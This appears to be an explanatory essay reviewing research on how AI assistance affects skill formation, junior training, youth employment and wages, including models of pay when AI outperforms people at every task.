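Over two years, Maya produces more by delegating from the start. Practice costs 4.3 cases a day for one year and gains 2.4 a day in every later year, so it pays for itself after she has worked alone for about 1.8 years. If *c* is the cost in the practice year, *g* the gain in each of *N* later years and *p* the chance that she will need the skill, practice is worthwhile when

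*p* × *N* × *g* > *c*.

If Maya expects to stay in the job for five more years, she should practise the skill if she is at least 36 percent likely to need it.

Delegating from the start is right if she plans to change careers soon, or if a colleague will always check the research. It may also be right if the AI is improving quickly. If only one case in 20 would go wrong without her checks, it would take almost nine years for practice to leave her better off than delegating from the start.

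She could also compromise by doing the research herself in one case out of four. She would then finish eight cases a day in her first year, only 1.6 fewer than if she delegated all the research. If this much practice was enough, she would make up the shortfall in eight months.

### What people learn when AI helps

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how much programmers learn from a task when they can use AI. Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

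The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 and wasn't significantly faster, but everyone in it finished, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI making more errors and having to fix them themselves. If so, people who delegated developed less of the skill they would most need for checking an AI's code.

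The researchers also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant.

| Use of the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find or check for errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
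| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts were almost as fast as those who delegated everything, and they learned much more. But the groups were tiny, and people who were keener to learn may have asked better questions.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments, with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent for the others, and they skipped more. But the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants mainly from the group without AI.

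A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71 percent of the final problems and the group without AI solving 77 percent. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Most people in the AI group had asked for answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. People who had access to the AI but ignored it solved 89 percent, although they had no more practice than the group without AI. This suggests they were more capable or more motivated from the start, so the advantage of asking for hints may also partly reflect who chose to ask for them.

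AI can build skill when it makes the learner do the work, but workplace assistants are usually meant to do the work for the user. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse once they lost access to it. A version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) cites randomised trials of AI tutors in subjects such as maths and English, some of which found gains equal to one or two years of ordinary schooling.

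Firms may find it hard to make people practise without AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about a quarter of the no-AI group used AI anyway, despite a strict warning. Firms may also not notice the loss of skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use capture how people apply existing skills much better than how they acquire new ones. Maya's first-year records would look best if she delegated everything.

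### Do experienced doctors lose skills?

People who already have a skill may lose it if they stop practising. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, describes the best-known evidence, a 2025 study of Polish endoscopists by Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, the doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres that introduced an AI to point out possible growths. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent in the 648 colonoscopies they did without the AI.

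The study wasn't randomised, so the fall of six percentage points in three months may be less alarming than it looks. For example, the doctors may have seen different kinds of patients in the second period.

A newer Norwegian trial didn't find the same effect (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

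| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. Once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for who did each colonoscopy, they found no clear change from before to after.

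For experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are precise enough to make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it much, which could explain the difference. Neither study is large enough to settle the question. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study of six doctors, found that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies.

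### Who pays for a novice to learn

Maya's practice costs her firm money, and she could leave for a rival as soon as she has learned to do research well. Gary Becker argued that firms therefore won't pay to teach skills that workers can use elsewhere. According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, employers cover the cost by giving juniors work that earns money while they learn. A law firm, for example, can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, the junior can no longer pay for her training this way.

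Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* (2025) models this bargain. A simplified version shows how it works. A junior lawyer has no savings, can't credibly promise to pay later, and can leave at any time with what she has learned. We ignore her living costs and assume that she otherwise works for nothing until she is fully trained, when she will produce *X* a year. The firm wants her to be productive quickly, but if it teaches her too much too soon, she will leave. The fastest it can safely teach her is at a rate that makes her output grow by the interest rate, *r*, each year. If training lasts *T* years, her output therefore starts at *X*e<sup>−*rT*</sup>. Because it grows as fast as the firm discounts future income, every year of her work has the same value today, and

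firm's gain = *T* × *X*e<sup>−*rT*</sup>.

This is largest when *T* = 1/*r*. If the interest rate is 10 percent, training lasts ten years, and she ends up producing e (about 2.72) times as much as at the start.

AI then takes over the simplest work, so the firm has to teach her more before she can do useful work. AI may also make fully trained lawyers more productive. The amounts below are in thousands of pounds.

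| | Yearly output when trained | Lowest output that beats AI | Years of training | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | 10 | 368 |
| AI does simple work | 100 | 50 | 6.9 | 347 |
| AI does most junior work | 100 | 80 | 2.2 | 179 |
| AI also helps trained lawyers | 150 | 80 | 6.3 | 503 |

In the third row, the firm stops hiring juniors if taking one on costs £200,000 of its partners' time, even though trained lawyers are as productive as ever.

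Garicano and Rayo call the second column divided by the third the expertise leverage ratio. If it is above e, training is certain to be at least as profitable as before AI, because the firm would have taught the junior to do more than the AI can at the outset anyway. A lower ratio puts training at risk but doesn't always end it. In the last row the ratio is 1.9, yet the firm gains more than it did before AI.

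Rayo suggests several remedies in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). Trainees could agree to accept lower pay for longer after their training, or governments could offer grants or loans. Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* proposes that firms automating junior jobs pay into a shared training fund.

However, a tax on all AI could backfire. In the model in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), managers also use AI to create new tasks, which juniors can learn from. Cheaper AI can therefore lead either to more learning or to a trap in which juniors learn nothing. Afrouzi and colleagues recommend taxing the profits from automating tasks and subsidising the creation of new ones at the same rate.

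Even if the number of junior jobs stays the same, novices may learn less. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models novices who learn by working alongside experts. If AI means the best experts need fewer novices, some novices get weaker mentors and later become weaker mentors themselves. Output rises at first but then grows more slowly. The opposite happens if AI saves the best experts so much supervision time that they take on more novices in total.

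### Are firms hiring fewer young people?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to see who has lost work since generative AI spread. After controlling for changes affecting whole firms, they found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable.

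Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, uses a different measure, which shows the gap widening from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. After November 2022, young people's employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Firms seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. The losses were mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and in those that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Employment of experienced workers grew in occupations that depend more on knowledge gained through practice. We would expect this pattern if AI has taken over the work that novices used to offer in return for training.

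But other causes could explain at least part of the gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which discouraged hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that higher rates don't explain why hiring fell most for the youngest workers in exposed jobs. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms or control for remote work. Other doubts are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They therefore don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

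Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign of the effect in unemployment. In the summer of 2026, recent graduates' unemployment was not unusually high compared with earlier summers, and it hadn't risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

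Both findings could be true. A graduate who doesn't get a programming job and becomes a shop manager widens the gap in the payroll data but isn't unemployed. She may still have lost the chance to learn programming at work.

### Teaching the skills that AI replaces

If firms train fewer novices, universities may have to teach more of what people used to learn at work. Rayo recommends teaching broad principles that help people direct AI and judge its output. Peterson worries that schools will instead teach the skills that AI replaces at work, because those tend to be the skills AI is most helpful for teaching.

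Suppose a school divides its teaching time between coding and negotiation. An hour of coding lessons adds £10 to a student's future yearly pay, and an hour of negotiation lessons adds £12. An AI tutor then doubles what students learn in an hour of coding. At today's wages, that hour now adds £20, so the school teaches more coding. But by the time its students graduate, AI has cut the value of coding skill by 60 percent, so the hour adds only £8.

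Peterson compares a "naive" school, which looks only at how well AI teaches, with one that also foresees AI's effect on wages. In his model, the mismatch between what the naive school teaches and what employers need grows steadily as AI spreads. The mismatch is worse if struggling with hard problems also builds persistence, because the AI tutor removes some of that struggle and the school doesn't measure persistence.

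The evidence for the main assumption is thin. Peterson asked 20 educators how much AI would improve the teaching of various skills, then had language models judge which skills AI would replace over the next five to ten years. Across 90 skills, the two rankings had a moderate correlation of 0.38, but this may be because the educators and the models both believe AI is good at anything with clear rules. Even if the assumption is right, teaching more coding isn't always a mistake. If the value of coding skill fell by only 30 percent, the hour would be worth £14, and the naive school would have chosen correctly.

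## What people earn if AI is better at every task

Peterson's school could teach negotiation because AI had cut the value of coding but not of negotiation. Suppose AI became better than people at both, and at everything else. Some people argue that people would still have work because of comparative advantage. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by Benzell and Fradkin, discusses the popular version of this argument, in which people are to AI as ants are to people. AI would still trade with people, on this view, because its time would be better spent on other tasks.

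Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or hold 50 consultations in an hour, while Nora can write 2 reports or hold 4 consultations. An hour of Nora's consultations saves the AI 4/50 of an hour, enough time to write 8 reports. If she wrote reports herself, she would add only 2. So as long as AI time is scarce, she should hold consultations, even though the AI is 12.5 times as fast at them.

But 4/50 of an hour is less than five minutes. If a firm can rent more AI time at $10 an hour, it can replace an hour of Nora's work for $0.80 and has no reason to pay her more than that. For her to earn $20 an hour, AI time would have to cost $250 an hour.

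She might not get even this work. If the AI needs 4.8 minutes to brief her and read her notes for each hour she works, hiring her saves nothing. A minimum wage above $0.80 would also prevent her from being hired, and she might do better growing her own food. Ricardo's argument proves that total output can rise when relative speeds differ and trading takes no time or money, but not that everyone's share is enough to live on.

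Whether $0.80 an hour is a very low wage depends on what it buys. At $10 an hour for AI time, a report costs $0.10, so Nora can buy 8 reports with an hour's pay. If the AI became twice as fast at both tasks, her pay would fall to $0.40, but reports would also cost half as much, so she could still buy 8. If it became twice as fast only at consultations, her pay would fall to $0.40 while reports still cost $0.10, so she could buy only 4. Rent and food are a bigger problem because both depend on land, and faster AI doesn't create more of it.

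### Pay tied to the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, extends this reasoning to a whole economy. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. If α(ω) is the computing needed to replace a person at work ω, someone with skill *s* who competes with AI earns

*W*(*s*) = *A* × max<sub>ω</sub> α(ω),

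where *A* is the value of a unit of computing and the maximum covers all the work that person can do. Nora saves the most computing by consulting, so her wage is $10 × 0.08.

Firms may leave some work to people even though AI could do it. The people doing it earn less than this formula gives, because firms would otherwise use AI. Restrepo expects such work to be what he calls supplementary, meaning that the economy can grow without more of it. It may include crafts and hospitality. AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, because growth would otherwise stall. The cost of computing then sets the pay of anyone still doing that work.

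Pay can fall suddenly or gradually. Suppose AI can't yet consult, and clients pay $10 a consultation. Nora does four an hour, so she earns $40 an hour. If AI time is plentiful when AI learns to consult, the price of a consultation falls to $0.20 and her pay falls to $0.80 an hour. If computing is so scarce that AI time costs $500 an hour, the AI's consultations also cost $10 each, and Nora can keep earning $40 an hour for now. Restrepo finds that when scarce computing limits automation throughout, wages change gradually and total wages rise.

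As computing grows, labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, that all existing computers together perform 10<sup>21</sup>, and that computers might eventually perform 10<sup>54</sup>. At that level, eight billion brains would supply less than one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of all computing. By the same estimates, today's computers have at most about 1/80,000 of those brains' computing power. The comparison is rough, because an AI may need much less computing than a brain to do the same work.

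Restrepo also proves that total wages, adjusted for prices, can't end up lower than before AI. Otherwise, some people could leave, set up an economy without AI and produce more than they did by staying. The proof assumes that only computing and human skill are scarce. If those people also needed land, they would have to outbid AI companies for it. Total income from wages and land would still rise, but workers who own no land could lose. Even if land isn't scarce, the theorem covers only workers as a group, so Nora could lose while others gain. Most income would go to the owners of computing, and Restrepo suggests sharing it through a universal income or public ownership.

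### Being better at coordination

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) studies how firms combine people and AI. Each worker, human or AI, has several task skills and an ability to coordinate. Better task skills raise output per worker at any firm size, while better coordination lets a firm grow larger before its members get in one another's way.

They assume that firms can rent unlimited copies of one AI at a fixed price, but that the number of people with each skill profile is fixed. Firms compete until they only break even, and people refuse work that pays less than their best alternative. If only the average skills in a firm matter, the most it will pay someone is

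bid = *r* + Σ<sub>d</sub> β<sub>d</sub>(*y*<sub>d</sub> − *y*<sub>d</sub><sup>M</sup>).

Here *r* is the rent of one AI copy, *y*<sub>d</sub> and *y*<sub>d</sub><sup>M</sup> are the person's and the AI's levels of capability *d*, and β<sub>d</sub> is what the firm will pay for one more unit of it. A person with the same capabilities as the AI is worth *r* to the firm, because hiring her lets it rent one fewer copy. Suppose the rent is $10 and a person is three units weaker than the AI at writing, where each unit is worth $1, but two units better at coordination, where each unit is worth $4. She is worth $10 − $3 + $8 = $15 to the firm. That is also her wage if the firm uses both people and AI and could hire more people like her.

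In the main example, six people are good at coding, six are good at writing, and two are weak at both but good at coordinating. The table gives their pay in multiples of the rent of one AI copy.

| | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI about as capable as the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI better than everyone at coding and writing | 0.39 | 0.48 |

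In the second row, everyone still has a job. A coder working alone is held back by poor writing, but a team of coders and writers isn't weak at either task and outperforms the AI. In the last row, the coordinators earn the most because they help increasingly productive AI copies work together, but they still earn less than half of what a copy costs.

If AI coordinates so well that doubling the number of copies more than doubles output, one giant AI firm takes over the largest market. In the example, some coordinators lose their jobs, while the coders and writers keep theirs in a smaller market, even though the AI is better at every task. Imas and colleagues consider only AI near the point where doubling the copies starts to more than double output, not what happens if it improves further.

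Another version of the model lets workers divide their time between tasks, which makes it possible to add coordination to Nora's example. The first person to join a firm of *m* AI copies, at the best size for an all-AI firm, is worth

*r* × [best relative speed + coordination lead × ln(1 + *m*)].

Nora's best relative speed is 4/50, or 0.08. If she leads by 0.1 in coordination and joins seven AI copies, her hour is worth $10 × (0.08 + 0.1 × 2.08) = $2.88. Without that lead, her hour is worth $0.80 again. Coordination can raise her pay a lot, but only while she is better at it than AI.

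### Bringing unsolved problems to someone else

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, reach a less bleak result for people who know less than AI. In their model, workers pass the problems they can't solve to someone more knowledgeable. Each solved problem earns 1 unit. Suppose an AI agent can solve 85 percent of problems and takes half as long to answer a request for help as to work on a problem from the start.

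An AI agent could earn 0.85 by itself, so it rents for 0.85, and a person with the same knowledge earns the same. Someone who can't solve any problems can still take them on and ask the AI about each one. She brings in 0.85 on average and pays 0.425 for half of an agent's time, which leaves her 0.425. Someone who can solve every problem can help about 13 AI agents with the ones they can't solve, and earns 2.

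In this model, the least knowledgeable person earns half as much as an AI agent, while an hour of Nora's work is worth only 8 percent of an hour of an AI's. The model assumes that a person can take on as many problems as an AI agent, and that there are always more problems than people and agents can take on together. Ide and Talamàs show that if computing outgrows the supply of problems, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, despite having a comparative advantage.

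*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) considers an AI that knows more than people in one area and less in another. The AI tries each problem first, and a person's wage equals the chance that she can solve a problem the AI couldn't. Suppose the AI fails to solve 60 of 100 problems and she solves 24 of those, for a wage of 0.40. The AI then improves in its weak area and solves 12 more. If she would have solved only two of those 12, she now solves 22 of the remaining 48, and her wage rises to 0.46 because she spends less time on problems she can't solve. If she would have solved all 12, she now solves only 12 of the 48, and her wage falls to 0.25.

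An improvement in the AI's weak area can raise a worker's pay only if the AI still knows less than she does there. Once it knows more than she does in both areas, she can't solve anything it fails at. This pay increase also depends on computing being plentiful. If computing is scarce, its owners keep the gain from people and AI working together. Scarce computing makes it more expensive to replace people, but it doesn't guarantee that they benefit.

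### Work that needs a person

*The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) argues that AI will never take over some tasks. Tasks in Wong's model combine knowledge that AI can learn from records with first-personal skill, which people gain by living through situations. A teacher uses first-personal skill to notice that a pupil has stopped listening. Wong assumes that AI has none of this skill, because experience itself isn't in its training data. If a task needs both the knowledge and the skill, and one can't make up for the other, AI produces nothing on that task, however cheap computing becomes.

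In Wong's simulation, if half of all tasks need a person, real pay for first-personal skill rises to about 4.5 times its level before AI, and pay for other skills rises to 3.3 times. If only a quarter of tasks need a person, pay for first-personal skill rises to about 15 times its earlier level, because spending concentrates on fewer tasks. Evidence he cites suggests that 15 to 35 percent of tasks need a person, but he warns against treating the 15-fold increase as a prediction. Pay for other skills can rise more than pay for first-personal skill if the tasks that need a person depend mainly on ordinary knowledge.

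Wong's main result is that as AI gets cheaper, almost all spending goes to tasks that only people can do, whereas Restrepo finds that almost all income goes to computing. Both results follow from their assumptions, which differ on whether AI can do every essential task at some finite cost. Wong's result requires AI to have no first-personal skill at all. In his model, each task goes to whoever produces more of it per dollar, so if AI had even a little of that skill, it would take over the tasks that need it once computing became cheap enough.

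Restrepo replies that enough computing can make up for a missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best people in the world, always available and never tired, and doubts that patients would insist on a person. This is plausible when the customer wants a result, but less convincing when the person is part of what the customer is buying, as at a concert or a football match, because more computing doesn't turn a machine into a human performer.

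The law can also require a person to approve every report an AI writes. If each approval takes two minutes, an AI that writes 100 reports an hour keeps more than three people busy. If the law only requires one named person to take responsibility for the firm's AI, that person might cover thousands of reports. Ide and Talamàs also model a broader restriction that lets AI give advice but not work by itself. In their model, the least knowledgeable people earn more under this restriction than they would with unrestricted AI, while the most knowledgeable earn less and total output is lower.

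Exceptions like these may cover few jobs. Suppose 100 people like Nora each want eight hours of work a day, and customers want 200 hours of consultations with a person each day at $30 an hour, which is enough work for 25 of them. The other 75 would do the work for less, so pay falls towards $0.80 unless lower prices attract many more customers. A licence could keep pay at $30 for the 25 by shutting the others out. Wong's model can't show this divide between the 25 and the other 75, because everyone in it has the same skills and can do the protected work. Demand for human services might grow as people get richer, but nobody knows whether it would grow enough to employ everyone who needs a wage.

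### What today's data can't settle

AI is not yet better than people at every task, and the best models still fail on about four in five of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. We therefore can't tell from today's wages whether Restrepo or Wong is right. Both expect people to be well paid for essential work that AI can't do, and disagree only about whether such work will last.

Wong finds that AI exposure scores largely leave out how much an occupation depends on relationships. For example, nurses and office clerks can get similar scores. This weakness in the scores doesn't show that AI can't do the relational part of nursing.

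Estimates by Ord (2026), cited by Imas and colleagues, offer some evidence on coordination. They imply that doubling the number of AI agents on a job raises output by only 39 to 60 percent. The estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner, and without a comparable figure for human teams, they don't show how much better people are at coordinating.

To test whether pay falls to the cost of computing, researchers would need an occupation where AI can do every task, the law allows it and customers accept it. Online freelancing comes closest. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which freelancers' jobs and earnings fell after generative AI arrived. But the remaining jobs were more complex, so AI had not yet taken over all the work.
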